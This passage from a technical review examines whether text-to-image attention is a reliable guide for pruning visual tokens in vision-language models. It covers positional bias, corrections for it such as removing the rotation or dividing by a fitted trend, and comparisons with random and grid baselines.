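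Endo and colleagues also pruned with the same modified score in the normal way, so that the model processed the full image first. The averages over the four benchmarks were then 16.7 for layer 3 and 27.3 for layer 8, compared with 17.7 and 28.3 when the model received only the selected tokens from the start. Processing the whole image for three or eight layers apparently brought no benefit, so better selection accounts for essentially all of the improvement between layers 3 and 8. This is the clearest evidence that attention can identify tokens the answer depends on. The experiment did not go beyond layer 8, though, so the claim about layer 16 still rests on accuracy after pruning and on examples.

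*DIPrune* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence that attention marks the relevant image tokens in slightly deeper layers. Its method ranks image tokens mainly by the average attention they receive from the text, and was compared with VisionZip and HoloV, which select tokens without using the question. All three methods kept 64 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 image tokens. When pruning moved from layer 6 to layer 10, VisionZip rose from 93.9 to 95.4 per cent of full performance, HoloV from 94.0 to 95.2, and Yang and colleagues' method from 94.6 to 97.7.

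Pruning at a later layer seems to add a bit more than one point by itself, however the tokens are ranked. The text-guided method gained about twice as much, which fits the idea that the text's attention becomes more informative in deeper layers. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the same method did badly when it pruned at layer 4 or earlier, and its gains flattened out from layer 12.

### High ranks that persist

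Yang and colleagues, however, don't think attention rankings are reliable by themselves. They took the 20 image tokens with the most text-to-image attention at layer 2 and followed them through the model. Nearly half kept high ranks, and the others sank gradually. The sets of top-ranked tokens overlapped substantially between layers 2 and 10, but not between layers 2 and 20. Yang and colleagues call this inertia, meaning that tokens that score high early keep scoring high, whether or not they are needed for the task, and take places that should go to other tokens.

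Persistence alone doesn't show that these tokens are irrelevant. If the question is about a dog and the dog's tokens rank highest at layer 2, we would want them to stay at the top. FastV depends on some persistence, since it applies a ranking from layer 2 to all the layers that follow. Following the tokens' ranks can't show that the persistent ones take up space needlessly, which would require removing them and finding that the answers don't get worse.

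The word "inertia" also suggests that early attention causes later attention, but a simpler possibility is that both have a common cause. A token's place in the sequence is the same at every layer, so a positional bias would keep the same tokens near the top of the attention ranking for as long as the bias lasted. The timing roughly fits, because Zhang and colleagues found that the bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B weakens after the tenth layer, and the overlap disappears somewhere between layers 10 and 20. Attention sinks could also keep the same tokens near the top.

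An image token's high rank at layer 2 is weak evidence that the token is needed to answer the question. The last text token has had only two layers to gather information from the question, so many of the same image tokens might have ranked highest for a different question. Agreement between layers 2 and 10 adds little support, because the two rankings probably share some errors. Rankings from layer 20 seem less affected by this problem.

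### Low ranks that rise

The other half of the problem concerns the tokens that FastV discards. In *Evading Visual Aphasia*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B without pruning on 2,000 samples from seven benchmarks and recorded the text-to-image attention at every layer. They then counted how many of the tokens that a ranking at layer 2 would have discarded entered the top group at later layers. They scored each image token by the highest attention it received from any text token, rather than by the attention it received from the last token.

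The share of discarded tokens that re-entered the top group peaked between layers 20 and 28. It was 13.5 per cent when the top group had 128 tokens, 20.3 per cent for 192 and 31.0 per cent for 288. The pattern was nearly the same on all seven benchmarks.

Those percentages represent many tokens because they are shares of a large pool. With a top group of 128, the ranking at layer 2 discards 448 tokens, and 13.5 per cent of 448 is about 60. Nearly half of the 128 most-attended tokens in the deep layers would therefore already be gone. Using a different method, Yang and colleagues similarly found that about 47 per cent of the key tokens in the final layer had low scores in the shallow layers.

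The same numbers also show that the ranking at layer 2 predicts the later one much better than chance. If the two rankings were unrelated, 22.2 per cent of the discarded tokens, or about 100, would enter the later top 128, and only 28 of that top 128 would have been in the top group at layer 2. The actual number is about 68. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the shallow ranking carries useful signal, though part of the agreement between the two rankings could again come from position, which their count does not separate from content.

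Even if attention marks the relevant image tokens, a low rank at layer 2 is a poor reason to discard a token for good. The guarantee from the formula at the start of this section covers only the layer where we measure the attention, and Ma and colleagues' count shows how often the attention changes in later layers. Pruning at layer 16 avoids much of this problem, but it saves only slightly more than half as much computation as pruning at layer 2.

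Ma and colleagues also describe the recovered tokens as semantically important. Their count does not establish this, because it only compares attention at one layer with attention at another. Removing those 60 tokens would test whether answers depend on them. In one of their illustrations, the question is about a small café sign in a picture with a large camel. The model answers "The Camel Cafe" after FastV's pruning, but the unpruned model also gets the name wrong, so the error is not clear evidence that pruning removed a needed token.

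Both groups of critics still use attention. Yang and colleagues score each token by its current attention rank, weighted 0.6, and its recent rise or fall in rank, weighted 0.4. Ma and colleagues prune at layers 2, 12, 22 and 28, and each time they first reserve up to 80 per cent of the places for the tokens with the highest last-token attention. In one comparison they filled the remaining places either by attention or by similarity to those top-ranked tokens, with the same schedule and number of tokens. Accuracy on GQA, a benchmark about objects and their relations, was 57.8 with attention and 61.0 with similarity, against 61.9 for the unpruned model. The very top of the attention ranking may therefore be useful for finding the tokens the model needs, even where the order further down is not.

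## The view that position distorts a usable signal

Pruning by raw attention discards many tokens that the answer depends on, but the ranking might be repairable. On this view, the attention an image token receives depends on both its relevance and its position in the sequence, and a method that removes the effect of position can still use the rest. Endo et al. and Zhao et al. both hold this view, though they disagree about where the positional effect comes from and therefore about how to remove it.

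Nearly all of the evidence for these corrections comes from the removal test of relevance. In this test, a correction counts as an improvement if the model answers more questions correctly with the same number of image tokens.

### Scoring without the rotation

Endo and colleagues attribute the bias to rotary position encoding, so they leave it out of the ranking score. The model still applies the rotation in every layer. At the pruning layer, the method recomputes the last text token's attention to the image tokens, using queries and keys without the rotation. It uses these weights only to rank the image tokens.

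In the formula for rotary scores, leaving out the rotation has the same effect as setting the relative distance $m-n$ to zero for every image token:

$$q^\top R_0\, k = q^\top k$$

Two patches with identical keys now always get the same score. The score can still depend on position through the keys, which come from hidden states that earlier layers computed with the rotation and the causal mask.

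Each row of the table gives the average score on four benchmarks for the model with the SigLIP encoder when 75 per cent of the image tokens are pruned.

| Benchmarks | No pruning | FastV, K = 3 | Without rotation, K = 3 | FastV, K = 8 | Without rotation, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 53.2 | 5.9 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 |
| Open-ended questions | 64.1 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
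| Closed-answer tests | 66.1 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 65.5 |

The correction nearly triples localisation scores at layer 3 and raises them by about a sixth at layer 8. Endo and colleagues think the gain is smaller at layer 8 because the original ranking is already less biased there. Even at layer 3, the correction recovers only about 11 of the 47 points that localisation loses to pruning, though some loss is unavoidable with three-quarters of the tokens gone.

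The benefit also varies between tasks. On OCID-Ref, the dataset of cluttered scenes, the score rises from 5.7 to 22.9, which is more than half of the unpruned model's 40.7. On RefCOCO it rises from 6.7 to 15.3, which is only a quarter of the unpruned model's 60.9. The score rises by almost ten points on TextVQA but falls by about one on VSR, a test of spatial relations.

In their supplement, Endo and colleagues repeated the test at layer 3 with a vision encoder that combines SigLIP with DINOv2. Removing the rotation raised the localisation average from 27.2 to 37.2, almost the same gain in points as before. The 27.2 is surprising because the uncorrected ranking scored only 5.9 with SigLIP alone. The difference, which they don't explain, suggests that the damage from a biased ranking depends heavily on the image features as well as on the language model's position encoding.

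Endo and colleagues warn that removing the rotation may have unintended effects on the attention weights. Training fitted the queries and keys to work with the rotation, and the last text token is never at distance zero from an image token, so the model never uses the unrotated score for these pairs. Zhao and colleagues tried the same change in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found no consistent gain.

The unrotated score is also the basis of FEATHER, Endo and colleagues' full pruning method, which has two stages:

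1. After layer 8, rank the image tokens by last-token attention without the rotation and keep the top share, $1-R$. Also keep an evenly spaced grid of tokens, every third one in each direction, whatever their scores.
2. After layer 16, rank the remaining tokens in the same way, this time without adding a grid, and keep a share of only $(1-R)^2$ of them.

The grid protects against mistakes at a depth where the ranking is still unreliable. By layer 16 the ranking is good enough to allow much heavier pruning. The version that saves 64 per cent of the operations on image tokens keeps only 3.3 per cent of the tokens, roughly 25, for the second half of the model. Endo and colleagues report a localisation average of 39.3 for this version, compared with 28.9 for PyramidDrop and 5.9 for FastV with similar amounts of computation.

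Most of FEATHER's advantage over FastV comes from changes other than the positional correction. Pruning at layer 8 instead of layer 3 raises FastV's score from 5.9 to 23.3. Removing the rotation then raises it to 27.3, adding the grid raises it to 35.6, and the two-stage version reaches 39.3. The gain from each step depends on the order, and removing the rotation first, while still pruning at layer 3, adds 11 points instead of 4. In either order, the later pruning layer and the grid account for much of the gain. A grid with no attention score also beats the unrotated ranking on localisation.

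### Local windows and a relaxed mask

A pruning method can also leave the scores unchanged and compare only tokens that lie close together. Wen and colleagues did this in a variant called Window FastV. It arranges the attention scores on the image grid, divides the grid into windows of equal size, and keeps the same number of top-scoring tokens in each window.

Small windows make most of the positional bias harmless. Suppose that each window is 4 by 4 patches, and that attention rises along the sequence as steeply as in FastV on VQAv2, where $\sigma = 0.91$. The first and last tokens of a window are 75 positions apart, out of 576. Position then gives the last token an advantage of

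$$e^{0.91 \times 75/576} \approx 1.13$$

or 13 per cent, compared with about 150 per cent across the whole image.

With 144 tokens left in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Window FastV preserved 93.2 per cent of full performance over eight benchmarks, compared with 89.8 per cent for FastV. With 64 tokens, the figures were 87.2 and 78.2 per cent. At 144 tokens, Window FastV scored higher than FastV on POPE (80.3 against 71.8) but lower on TextVQA (50.8 against 53.6). Its fixed quota per window could easily lower the TextVQA score, because the writing in a picture often occupies one small area, and a window that lies entirely on a street sign keeps no more tokens than a window of empty sky.

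The windows helped very little with localisation. With 77.8 per cent of the tokens pruned, average accuracy over eight splits of the RefCOCO datasets rose from 18.8 to 20.2 per cent, while the unpruned model scored about 58 per cent. Almost every score is a multiple of 1/101, which suggests that Wen and colleagues used about 100 examples per split. If so, the gain is 11 more correct answers out of some 800, which could easily be due to chance.

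The windows also spread the kept tokens over the whole picture. That alone might improve the answers, even if the scores within each window were noise. Wen and colleagues present the result as evidence for spatial uniformity, and their random selection did even better. Window FastV therefore shows that clustering is harmful, but gives little evidence that the attention scores are useful once the clustering is removed.

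Pathak and Han (2026), in *ASAP*, change the attention computation itself. They argue that a causal mask suits text, which has a natural order, but makes little sense for a picture, where it prevents the top-left patch from attending to anything below it. Their method keeps the mask for text tokens and relaxes it between image tokens. They apply it at layer 2, in these steps:

1. For each image token $j$, add up the raw scores $W_{i,j}$, before the softmax, that it gets from all image tokens $i$.
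2. Rescale these sums to run from 0 to 1, which gives $\hat{s}_j$.
3. Let earlier image tokens attend to the later token $j$, but multiply the unnormalised weight by $\lambda_j = \lambda_{\max}\,\hat{s}_j$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is at most 1.
4. Keep the top-ranked image tokens, merge those that nearly duplicate each other, and fill the free places with the best of the discarded tokens.

A later token that scores high in the first step becomes almost fully visible to earlier tokens, while a low-scoring one stays nearly hidden.

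Pathak and Han tested the parts separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B with about 128 tokens left. Replacing FastV's ranking with the one from the relaxed mask raised TextVQA from 53.05 to 56.28 and MME from 1,283 to 1,375. Adding merging and refilling raised the scores to 57.41 and 1,472.

We can't attribute the first of these gains to a positional correction, because the comparison changes the source of the attention scores as well as the mask. Step 1 sums attention from image queries, whereas FastV uses attention from the last text token. The sums also don't depend on the user's question, since it comes after the image. The gain might have occurred because the last text token's attention was a poor guide for pruning at layer 2, with or without a positional bias.

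The new score also depends on position. A token in the middle of the image sequence is on average about 144 positions away from the other image tokens, while a token at either end is about 288 away. Pathak and Han believe that rotary scores fall with distance. If they are right, a sum over all image queries would favour the middle of the image. They also added only the mask to FastV and report gains on every benchmark they tried, but they don't specify whether they still ranked image tokens by attention from the last text token. A cleaner test would keep last-token attention as the score and change only the mask.

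### Dividing by the positional trend

Zhao and colleagues make no change to how the model computes attention. They assume that the attention $a_i$ on image token $i$ is a product,

$$a_i = b_i \cdot \hat{a}_i$$

where $b_i$ depends only on position and $\hat{a}_i$ only on content. Anyone who can estimate $b_i$ can divide by it and rank the tokens by what is left.

A product is a reasonable first guess because if position adds $\beta_i$ to a token's raw score, the exponential in the softmax multiplies the token's weight by $e^{\beta_i}$, and the shared denominator doesn't affect the ranking. The product can only be approximate, since the effect of distance under rotary encoding depends on the query and the key, and FastV averages over heads whose positional factors may differ.

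To estimate $b_i$, Zhao and colleagues use least squares to fit their exponential curve, $f(x) = \mu e^{\sigma x}$, to the attention scores from many images. They then divide each new score by the curve's value at that token's position. Separately, they set the scores of padding tokens to zero. The rest of the pruning method is unchanged.

In this example, the attention scores are invented and the question is about a kite. Two image tokens lie in the same column, one on the kite in row 4 and the other on the grass in row 22. The trend has $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.91$, and the attention is in thousandths.

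| | Kite | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the sequence, $x$ | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Attention | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Trend, $f(x)$ | 1.18 | 2.34 |
| Attention divided by trend | 1.69 | 1.28 |

FastV would rank the grass above the kite. Dividing each one's attention by the usual amount for its position reverses the order, because the kite gets 69 per cent more than usual and the grass only 28 per cent more.

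Zhao and colleagues tested this correction on LLaVA-1.5-7B, pruned from 576 image tokens to 128. They also tried a simpler version, which divides by the average attention at each position without fitting a curve. The first column of numbers is the average over ten benchmarks.

| Ranking | Average | VQAv2 | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 59.6 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 72.0 |
| Divided by average attention | 59.8 | 72.2 | 56.8 | 76.7 |
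| Divided by fitted curve | 61.7 | 76.0 | 57.7 | 77.6 |
| Fitted curve, padding also removed | 62.5 | 76.6 | 58.0 | 83.1 |
| No pruning | 63.1 | 78.5 | 58.2 | 85.9 |

Dividing by the fitted curve recovers 2.1 of the 3.5 points lost to pruning, and also removing the padding tokens brings the total to 2.9. About half of the 2.1 points come from two benchmarks, POPE and MM-Vet (a test of combined visual skills), but no benchmark score falls.

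With both steps, all five of the other pruning methods tested also improved. HiMAP gained 2.4 points, PyramidDrop 1.1 and SparseVLM 0.4. On VQAv2, HiMAP and FastV had the steepest selection slopes and SparseVLM the gentlest, so the methods that clustered most at the bottom also gained most. We would expect this if the clustering caused the harm, but four methods are a small sample, and removing the padding also contributes to these gains. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, FastV gained only 0.9 points.

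The correction also helps less when pruning happens at a deeper layer. On TextVQA, the full correction added 1.3 points when FastV pruned at layer 1 and 0.1 points at layer 16. The bias is weaker at layer 16, but there was also almost no room to improve there, because FastV's uncorrected score was already 58.0, just 0.2 points below the unpruned model's.

For FastV on VQAv2, the correction reduces the attention slope from 0.91 to −0.01 and the selection slope from 2.56 to −0.10. Across the four methods and four benchmarks in that comparison, the corrected selection slopes range from −0.50 to 0.37. At a slope of −0.50, the method keeps the last token 0.6 times as often as the first, and at 0.37, it keeps the last token 1.4 times as often.

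A slope near zero after correction shows that the division removed the positional trend. Dividing one exponential curve by another subtracts their exponents, so dividing the scores by a curve that fits them will flatten them almost automatically. Random scores with the same trend would flatten just as well. Evidence that the corrected ranking finds relevant tokens has to come from the accuracy of the model's answers after pruning.

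*D2Pruner*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, estimates a full map of the model's average attention from 1,000 random COCO images, using a general request to describe the picture. For a new image and question, it divides the attention at each position by this average (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If the new image has a different number of tokens, it resizes the map by interpolation. The map can take any shape, so unlike an exponential curve, it can also correct the preference for the edges of the image in InternVL and QwenVL.

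Zhang, Yu and colleagues report large improvements on the RefCOCO datasets. With 60 per cent of the tokens pruned in LLaVA-1.5-7B, their method preserved 85.9 per cent of full localisation performance, compared with 70.8 per cent for FastV. With 90 per cent pruned in InternVL-2.5-8B, the figures were 85.7 and 34.5 per cent. But the method also excludes tokens that closely resemble ones it has already chosen, to keep the selection diverse. The researchers tested the division alone on general questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and on localisation with LLaVA-1.5-7B. It beat FastV on both, and adding diversity improved the results further, but they show this comparison only as a chart.

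Dividing by the averaged map produced only a small gain in Zhao and colleagues' test, even though both groups use the same basic idea. It lowered the score on eight of their ten benchmarks, and the mean score rose only because POPE and MM-Vet each gained almost five points. Zhao and colleagues say that the averaged map is noisy and unstable, and that dividing by it leaves a clear positional trend.

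That leftover trend is odd. If $a_i^j$ is the attention on position $i$ in image $j$, and $\bar{a}_i$ is its average over $N$ images, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{a_i^j}{\bar{a}_i} = 1$$

at every position. On the images that supplied the average, division must leave no trend at all. Any trend on other images has to come from a difference between the two sets, and noise in the average would more naturally produce scatter than a slope. The calibration images may have had a different typical layout or different padding. In that case, the average contained something about the pictures as well as the model's positional bias.

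Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PosPrune*, also got better results from a smooth curve. They estimate the positional bias from 800 MME samples, fit a polynomial to it, and subtract the polynomial from the attention at layer 2. With a cubic polynomial, LLaVA-1.5-7B's MME score rose from 1,746 without correction to 1,792, and its ScienceQA score rose from 67.8 to 68.2. A degree-five polynomial can follow the data more closely, but it lowered the MME score to 1,663. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to "semantic noise", meaning traces of what the 800 pictures showed. They chose the cubic using the same two benchmarks, so its reported gains may be somewhat overstated.

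Subtraction and division rest on different assumptions about the bias. Suppose that one token near the top and another near the bottom both get twice the usual attention for their positions. Division ranks them equally, but subtraction ranks the bottom token first because the usual attention there is higher, so doubling it adds more. Neither paper compares the two corrections directly.

### Whether average attention is free of content

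Zhang, Yu and colleagues computed their average map from 1,000 real photographs, so it keeps whatever those photographs have in common. They nevertheless describe it as the model's default attention when "no meaningful visual information is present".

The product from the previous section shows what this does to the correction. Write $c_i^j$ for the part of the attention that depends on the content at position $i$ in image $j$, and $\bar{c}_i$ for its average over the calibration images. Then

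$$a_i^j = b_i\, c_i^j, \qquad \bar{a}_i = b_i\, \bar{c}_i, \qquad \frac{a_i^j}{\bar{a}_i} = \frac{c_i^j}{\bar{c}_i}$$

Division cancels the positional factor, but it also divides each token's content score by $\bar{c}_i$, the average content score at that position. This is harmless only if $\bar{c}_i is the same at every position, which is doubtful because photographs tend to have typical layouts. If text tokens attend more to some regions because the content there is more relevant, division removes that preference along with the bias.

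In the kite example, dividing by the full trend could wrongly reverse the order of the two tokens. Suppose that only about half of the trend's slope comes from position, so that the purely positional curve has $\sigma = 0.45$, and the rest exists because the lower parts of photographs matter more to the questions. The correct divisors are then 1.09 for the kite token and 1.52 for the grass token, which gives corrected scores of 1.84 and 1.97, so the grass token should have stayed ahead. In this example, the reversal is justified only if the positional slope is more than 0.54, or about 60 per cent of the measured slope.

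Removing the rotation avoids this problem. It requires no average over images, so it leaves a real preference for lower regions intact. Window FastV doesn't use an average either, but it keeps an equal number of tokens from each part of the picture, which discards that preference altogether.

There is some evidence that average attention does reflect image content. On ScienceQA, Zhao and colleagues' correction overshoots, leaving all four pruning methods with a slight bias toward the top of the image. For FastV, the correction lowers the attention slope by 0.84 on ScienceQA and by between 0.83 and 0.92 on the other three benchmarks. They seem to have used one curve for all four benchmarks, which was too steep for science illustrations. A trend caused by position alone should have fitted illustrations and photographs equally well, although differences in padding could also explain part of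 the mismatch.

Wang and colleagues measured how unevenly content is spread in COCO photographs. They divided LLaVA-1.5's grid of patches into 36 blocks and calculated how varied the image features were within each one, using the log-determinant of the features' covariance matrix. The 16 central blocks consistently had more varied features than the 20 at the edge. Their method therefore discards half of the image tokens in the edge region, but only a quarter of those in the centre, before the tokens reach the language model.

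*RoRA* (2026) treats an average map as a source of information about content. Following *D2Pruner*, it estimates positional bias from the average map over 1,000 GQA images with the prompt "Please describe the image." It then computes a second average over the same images with a prompt to list all visible objects, and uses it as a guide to where objects are likely to be. The two averages differ only in the prompt. If the second contains information about where objects usually are, the first probably does too, since describing a picture also involves attending to its objects.

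One argument for this view is that the bias looks the same across different sets of images. Wang and colleagues compared two separate groups of 800 MME samples, and also compared a group of MME samples with an equally large group from POPE. The bias curves were very similar both times, and the correlations rose as the samples grew. They conclude that the bias comes from the model's architecture rather than the task. But the rising correlations show only that each average becomes more stable as its sample grows, and a layout common to the images could also make the curves similar.

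Their best reply to the objection is in how they estimate the bias. They don't use average attention at layer 2 by itself. They take the attention at layer 2 minus the attention at layer 20 for the same input, and average that difference. Their reasoning is that the deep layer mainly reflects content, so a regularity in the pictures should appear in both layers and cancel. Writing $A^{(2)}(x)$ and $A^{(20)}(x)$ for the attention at the two layers on input $x$, and $E$ for the average over the calibration samples, the corrected score before any smoothing is

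$$A^{(2)}(x) - E\big[A^{(2)} - A^{(20)}\big] = \Big(A^{(2)}(x) - E\big[A^{(2)}\big]\Big) + E\big[A^{(20)}\big]$$

The first term on the right is how far this input differs from the layer-2 average. The second term adds back the average attention at layer 20. If the important content in photographs is usually in certain places, and layer 20 attends to those places, the correction restores that preference.

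This is a good answer as long as layer 20 has no positional bias of its own, because the formula would restore that bias too. In Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' plots, the bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B weakens in deeper layers but does not vanish, so layer 20 probably has some. Subtracting layer 20 therefore probably protects most of the real regularity but leaves some bias in place.

Correcting with a smooth curve limits how much real signal can be lost. Dividing by an exponential can wrongly remove only a real difference between the top and bottom of the picture, so it leaves any preference for the centre intact. A full average map can remove any regularity that the calibration images share, which might be why it did worse than the fitted curve in Zhao and colleagues' test.

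Shuffling the image tokens would separate position from layout more directly. We could take the image tokens of many ordinary pictures, put them in a random order before they enter the language model, and average the last-token attention at each position. Sky and grass would appear equally often at every position, so any remaining trend would have to come from position. The model might still work on such unusual input. When Endo and colleagues shuffled the position numbers of the image tokens for a different purpose, their unpruned model scored 75.8 on VQAv2, compared with 78.9 normally, although it could no longer localise objects.

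If the shuffled pictures produced the same curve as ordinary ones, average attention would reflect practically no image content. If their curve was flatter, the difference would measure how much real regularity the division removes. Pruning with each curve on a localisation task would then show whether that loss matters. Dividing by too steep a curve keeps fewer tokens from the bottom of the picture, so it should lower accuracy on objects there without an equal gain on objects higher up.

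## The view that text-to-image attention is a poor guide even without positional bias

Correcting for position raises accuracy after pruning, but Zhang and colleagues argue that text-to-image attention has a second fault, which they call dispersion. They mean that the last text token spreads its attention so thinly over the image tokens that it is hard to pick out the important ones by ranking their scores. If they are right, correcting for position fixes only part of the problem, and a pruning method would do better with a different signal.

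### Flat attention and unstable rankings

Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of attention weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B: ordinary last-token attention, last-token attention with every image token assigned the same position, and the attention that the summary token in CLIP, the vision encoder, gives to the image patches. The top 20 per cent of image tokens received about 80 per cent of the summary token's attention. Last-token attention was spread clearly more evenly, even when every image token had the same position.

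Entropy is the usual measure of flatness. For attention weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that sum to one, it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is zero if one token receives all the attention, and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, if all $n$ tokens receive equal attention. The table shows two invented attention distributions over five image tokens.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
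| Concentrated | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.09 |
| Flat | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.61 |

Suppose we keep two tokens, and a harmless rewording of the question moves each raw score (before the softmax) up or down by as much as 0.1. Each weight then changes by up to about 10 per cent relative to the others. In the flat row, B could fall to 0.19 while E, the lowest-ranked token, rises to 0.20 and takes its place. In the concentrated row, B stays above 0.22 and C below 0.09, so we always keep A and B.

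The example depends heavily on the assumption that the rewording disturbs both rows equally. If we multiplied all the raw scores behind the flat row by 20, the weights would become roughly 0.62, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. These are close to the weights in the concentrated row, but the order of the tokens is the same and the disturbances are also 20 times larger, so the ranking is no more stable than before. A ranking is unstable when the gaps between the scores are small relative to the noise in the scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how flat the scores are but not how noisy. Rewording the questions and counting how many of the kept tokens change would measure the noise directly.

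Averaging over heads also flattens attention. If each of 32 heads put all its attention on a different token, the average would be even over those 32 tokens. Zhang and colleagues averaged the encoder's attention over heads as well, so averaging does not explain away its contrast with text-to-image attention. But a flat average is weak evidence that text-to-image attention is spread out within every head.

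*SinkPruner* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) reports that the entropy of text-to-image attention at the pruning layer is 6.359 for SparseVLM and 4.851 for the paper's own method, which removes redundant image tokens before the language model receives them. Li, Hu and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as a sign that the language model selects tokens with more confidence.

The drop may only reflect the number of tokens. The natural logarithm of 576 is 6.356, and that of 128 is 4.852. When the target is 64 tokens, Li and colleagues' method first passes two groups of 64 tokens and one merged token to the language model. They don't state the base of the logarithm or the number of tokens behind their figures, but if they used natural logarithms and this setting, attention was almost perfectly even in both cases.

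Attention this uniform would be hard to reconcile with other measurements. The positional slopes that Zhao and colleagues found for SparseVLM would alone put the entropy at least 0.05 below the maximum. The entropy of 6.359 is also slightly above the maximum possible for 576 tokens. The two entropies are therefore poor evidence that attention is either dispersed or concentrated.

### Position-neutral attention against a random choice

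Accuracy after pruning is a more direct test. When Zhang and colleagues gave all image tokens the same position, pruning by last-token attention improved on every benchmark they tried. It still did worse than pruning at random on some of them, most clearly on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. Pruning by the vision encoder's attention did best on all of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between last-token attention and random pruning to dispersion.

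POPE scores may simply reflect how much of the picture the remaining tokens cover. A question can name any object in the picture, and a model that has lost every token on that object will probably say it is absent. Zhang and colleagues score POPE by F1, which combines the share of present objects that the model finds with the share of its yes answers that are correct. With FastV and only 29 tokens left, F1 falls to about 35. If half of the questions are about objects that are present, the model must have said that most of those objects were absent.

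A comparison elsewhere in the same paper supports this explanation. When 64 tokens were kept, choosing them by the encoder's attention instead of at random improved the TextVQA score by 5 per cent but the POPE score by only 1.5 per cent. The encoder's attention is highly concentrated, so if dispersion were the main problem on POPE, choosing by that attention should have beaten random choice by more.

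### Random choice, pooling and an even grid

Wen and colleagues tested two baselines that use neither attention nor the question. One keeps a random subset of image tokens. The other, pooling, averages neighbouring image tokens at the second layer of the language model, so some information from every patch remains. The table shows the share of its full performance that LLaVA-1.5-7B preserved over eight benchmarks.

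| Method | 144 tokens left (%) | 64 tokens left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 96.4 | 87.6 |
| Random | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| SparseVLM | 93.5 | 87.3 |
| FastV | 89.8 | 78.2 |

A carefully designed ranking should do at least as well as random selection, so these results are a serious problem for FastV, though the average somewhat exaggerates it. With 144 tokens left, half of the gap between FastV and random selection comes from the Chinese version of MMBench, where FastV scored 42.1 and random selection 54.1. That 42.1 may be unusually low, since Zhang and colleagues list FastV at 51.4 on the same benchmark with fewer tokens. Over the other seven benchmarks, FastV preserved about 92.3 per cent of full performance and random selection 95.3.

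TextVQA is an exception. With 144 tokens left, SparseVLM scored 54.9 and FastV 53.6, while pooling scored 53.4 and random selection 51.7. Covering the image evenly seems to lower scores on this benchmark, as it did with Window FastV.

On the RefCOCO datasets, with 77.8 per cent of the tokens pruned, random selection averaged 23.2 per cent accuracy and pooling 22.7, compared with 18.8 for FastV. Each split had about 100 examples, so random selection got about 35 more answers right than FastV out of 800, a difference that could arise by chance, but not often.

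SparseVLM scored 4.8 per cent on RefCOCO, which is too far behind to be chance. Its selections lean less towards the bottom of the image than FastV's, so positional bias is unlikely to be the reason. But its repeated pruning and recycling could damage localisation even if its attention scores were good.

These comparisons use attention with its positional bias intact. To test whether attention is a poor guide even without that bias, we need the baselines that Endo and colleagues compared with attention without the rotation. The simplest baseline keeps every second image token in each direction, 196 in total, whatever the picture shows. The combined method uses the rule from FEATHER's first stage, which adds a sparser grid to unrotated attention.

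| Pruning layer and selection | RefCOCO | OCID-Ref | Localisation average | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3, attention without rotation | 15.3 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 41.6 |
| K = 3, even grid | 33.3 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 41.4 |
| K = 3, combined | 27.7 | 29.1 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| K = 8, attention without rotation | 29.2 | 27.1 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| K = 8, even grid | 34.8 | 24.6 | 30.3 | 42.2 |
| K = 8, combined | 38.8 | 32.0 | 35.6 | 51.7 |

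At layer 3, the grid scores 28.0 on localisation and attention scores only 16.7. The grid leaves tokens on every object of reasonable size, and because these tokens keep their position numbers, the model can still locate the object's edges to within a patch or two. On OCID-Ref, attention beats the grid at both layers. On TextVQA, it leads by only 0.2 points at layer 3 but by almost 7 points at layer 8.

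Moving pruning from layer 3 to layer 8 raised the grid's scores by only 2.3 points on localisation and 0.8 on TextVQA, while attention's scores rose by 10.6 and 7.4. This fits Endo and colleagues' other evidence that the ranking improves between those layers. The evidence that attention is a poor guide is strong at layer 3, where FastV prunes, but by layer 8 it holds only for some tasks.

Attention and the grid also seem to complement each other. Combining them gives the best results on all four measures at layer 8, although at layer 3 the combination is slightly below the grid on localisation. Some of its lead at layer 8 may come from keeping more tokens. It saves 50 per cent of the operations on image tokens there, compared with 55 per cent for the grid and 56 per cent for attention.

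An elaborate selection method can do worse than a grid. Endo and colleagues also tried a clustering method that doesn't use the question. It favours tokens that have many close neighbours in feature space and are far from other such tokens. It scored 23.9 on localisation at layer 3 and 23.6 at layer 8, below the grid both times.

### Signals from the vision encoder

Zhang and colleagues' own method, VisPruner, prunes before the language model starts. It works as follows:

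1. Take the summary token's attention in CLIP's second-to-last layer and average it over heads.
2. Keep the image tokens with the most attention, up to a set share of the budget.
3. Among the remaining tokens, measure how similar each pair of feature vectors is, and repeatedly remove those that most resemble others.
4. Stop when the rest of the budget is full, put all the kept tokens back in their original order, and pass them to the language model.

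The third step is a form of diversity selection. If a picture has 200 patches of nearly identical sky, a few of them contain most of the useful information about the sky. Zhang and colleagues added this step because the encoder's attention tends to fall on foreground objects, and a question may be about the background.

Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. Li and colleagues use the same measure in a rule that adds tokens one at a time instead of removing them. If $S$ is the set already kept and $C$ the set of remaining candidates, the next token is

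$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in C}\ \max_{s \in S}\ \cos(x, s)$$

For each candidate, the rule finds the most similar token already in the set, then picks the candidate for which that similarity is lowest. A second patch of sky has a near-duplicate in the set and has to wait, while a patch of a red kite goes in early. (In practice they add 16 tokens per round to save time.)

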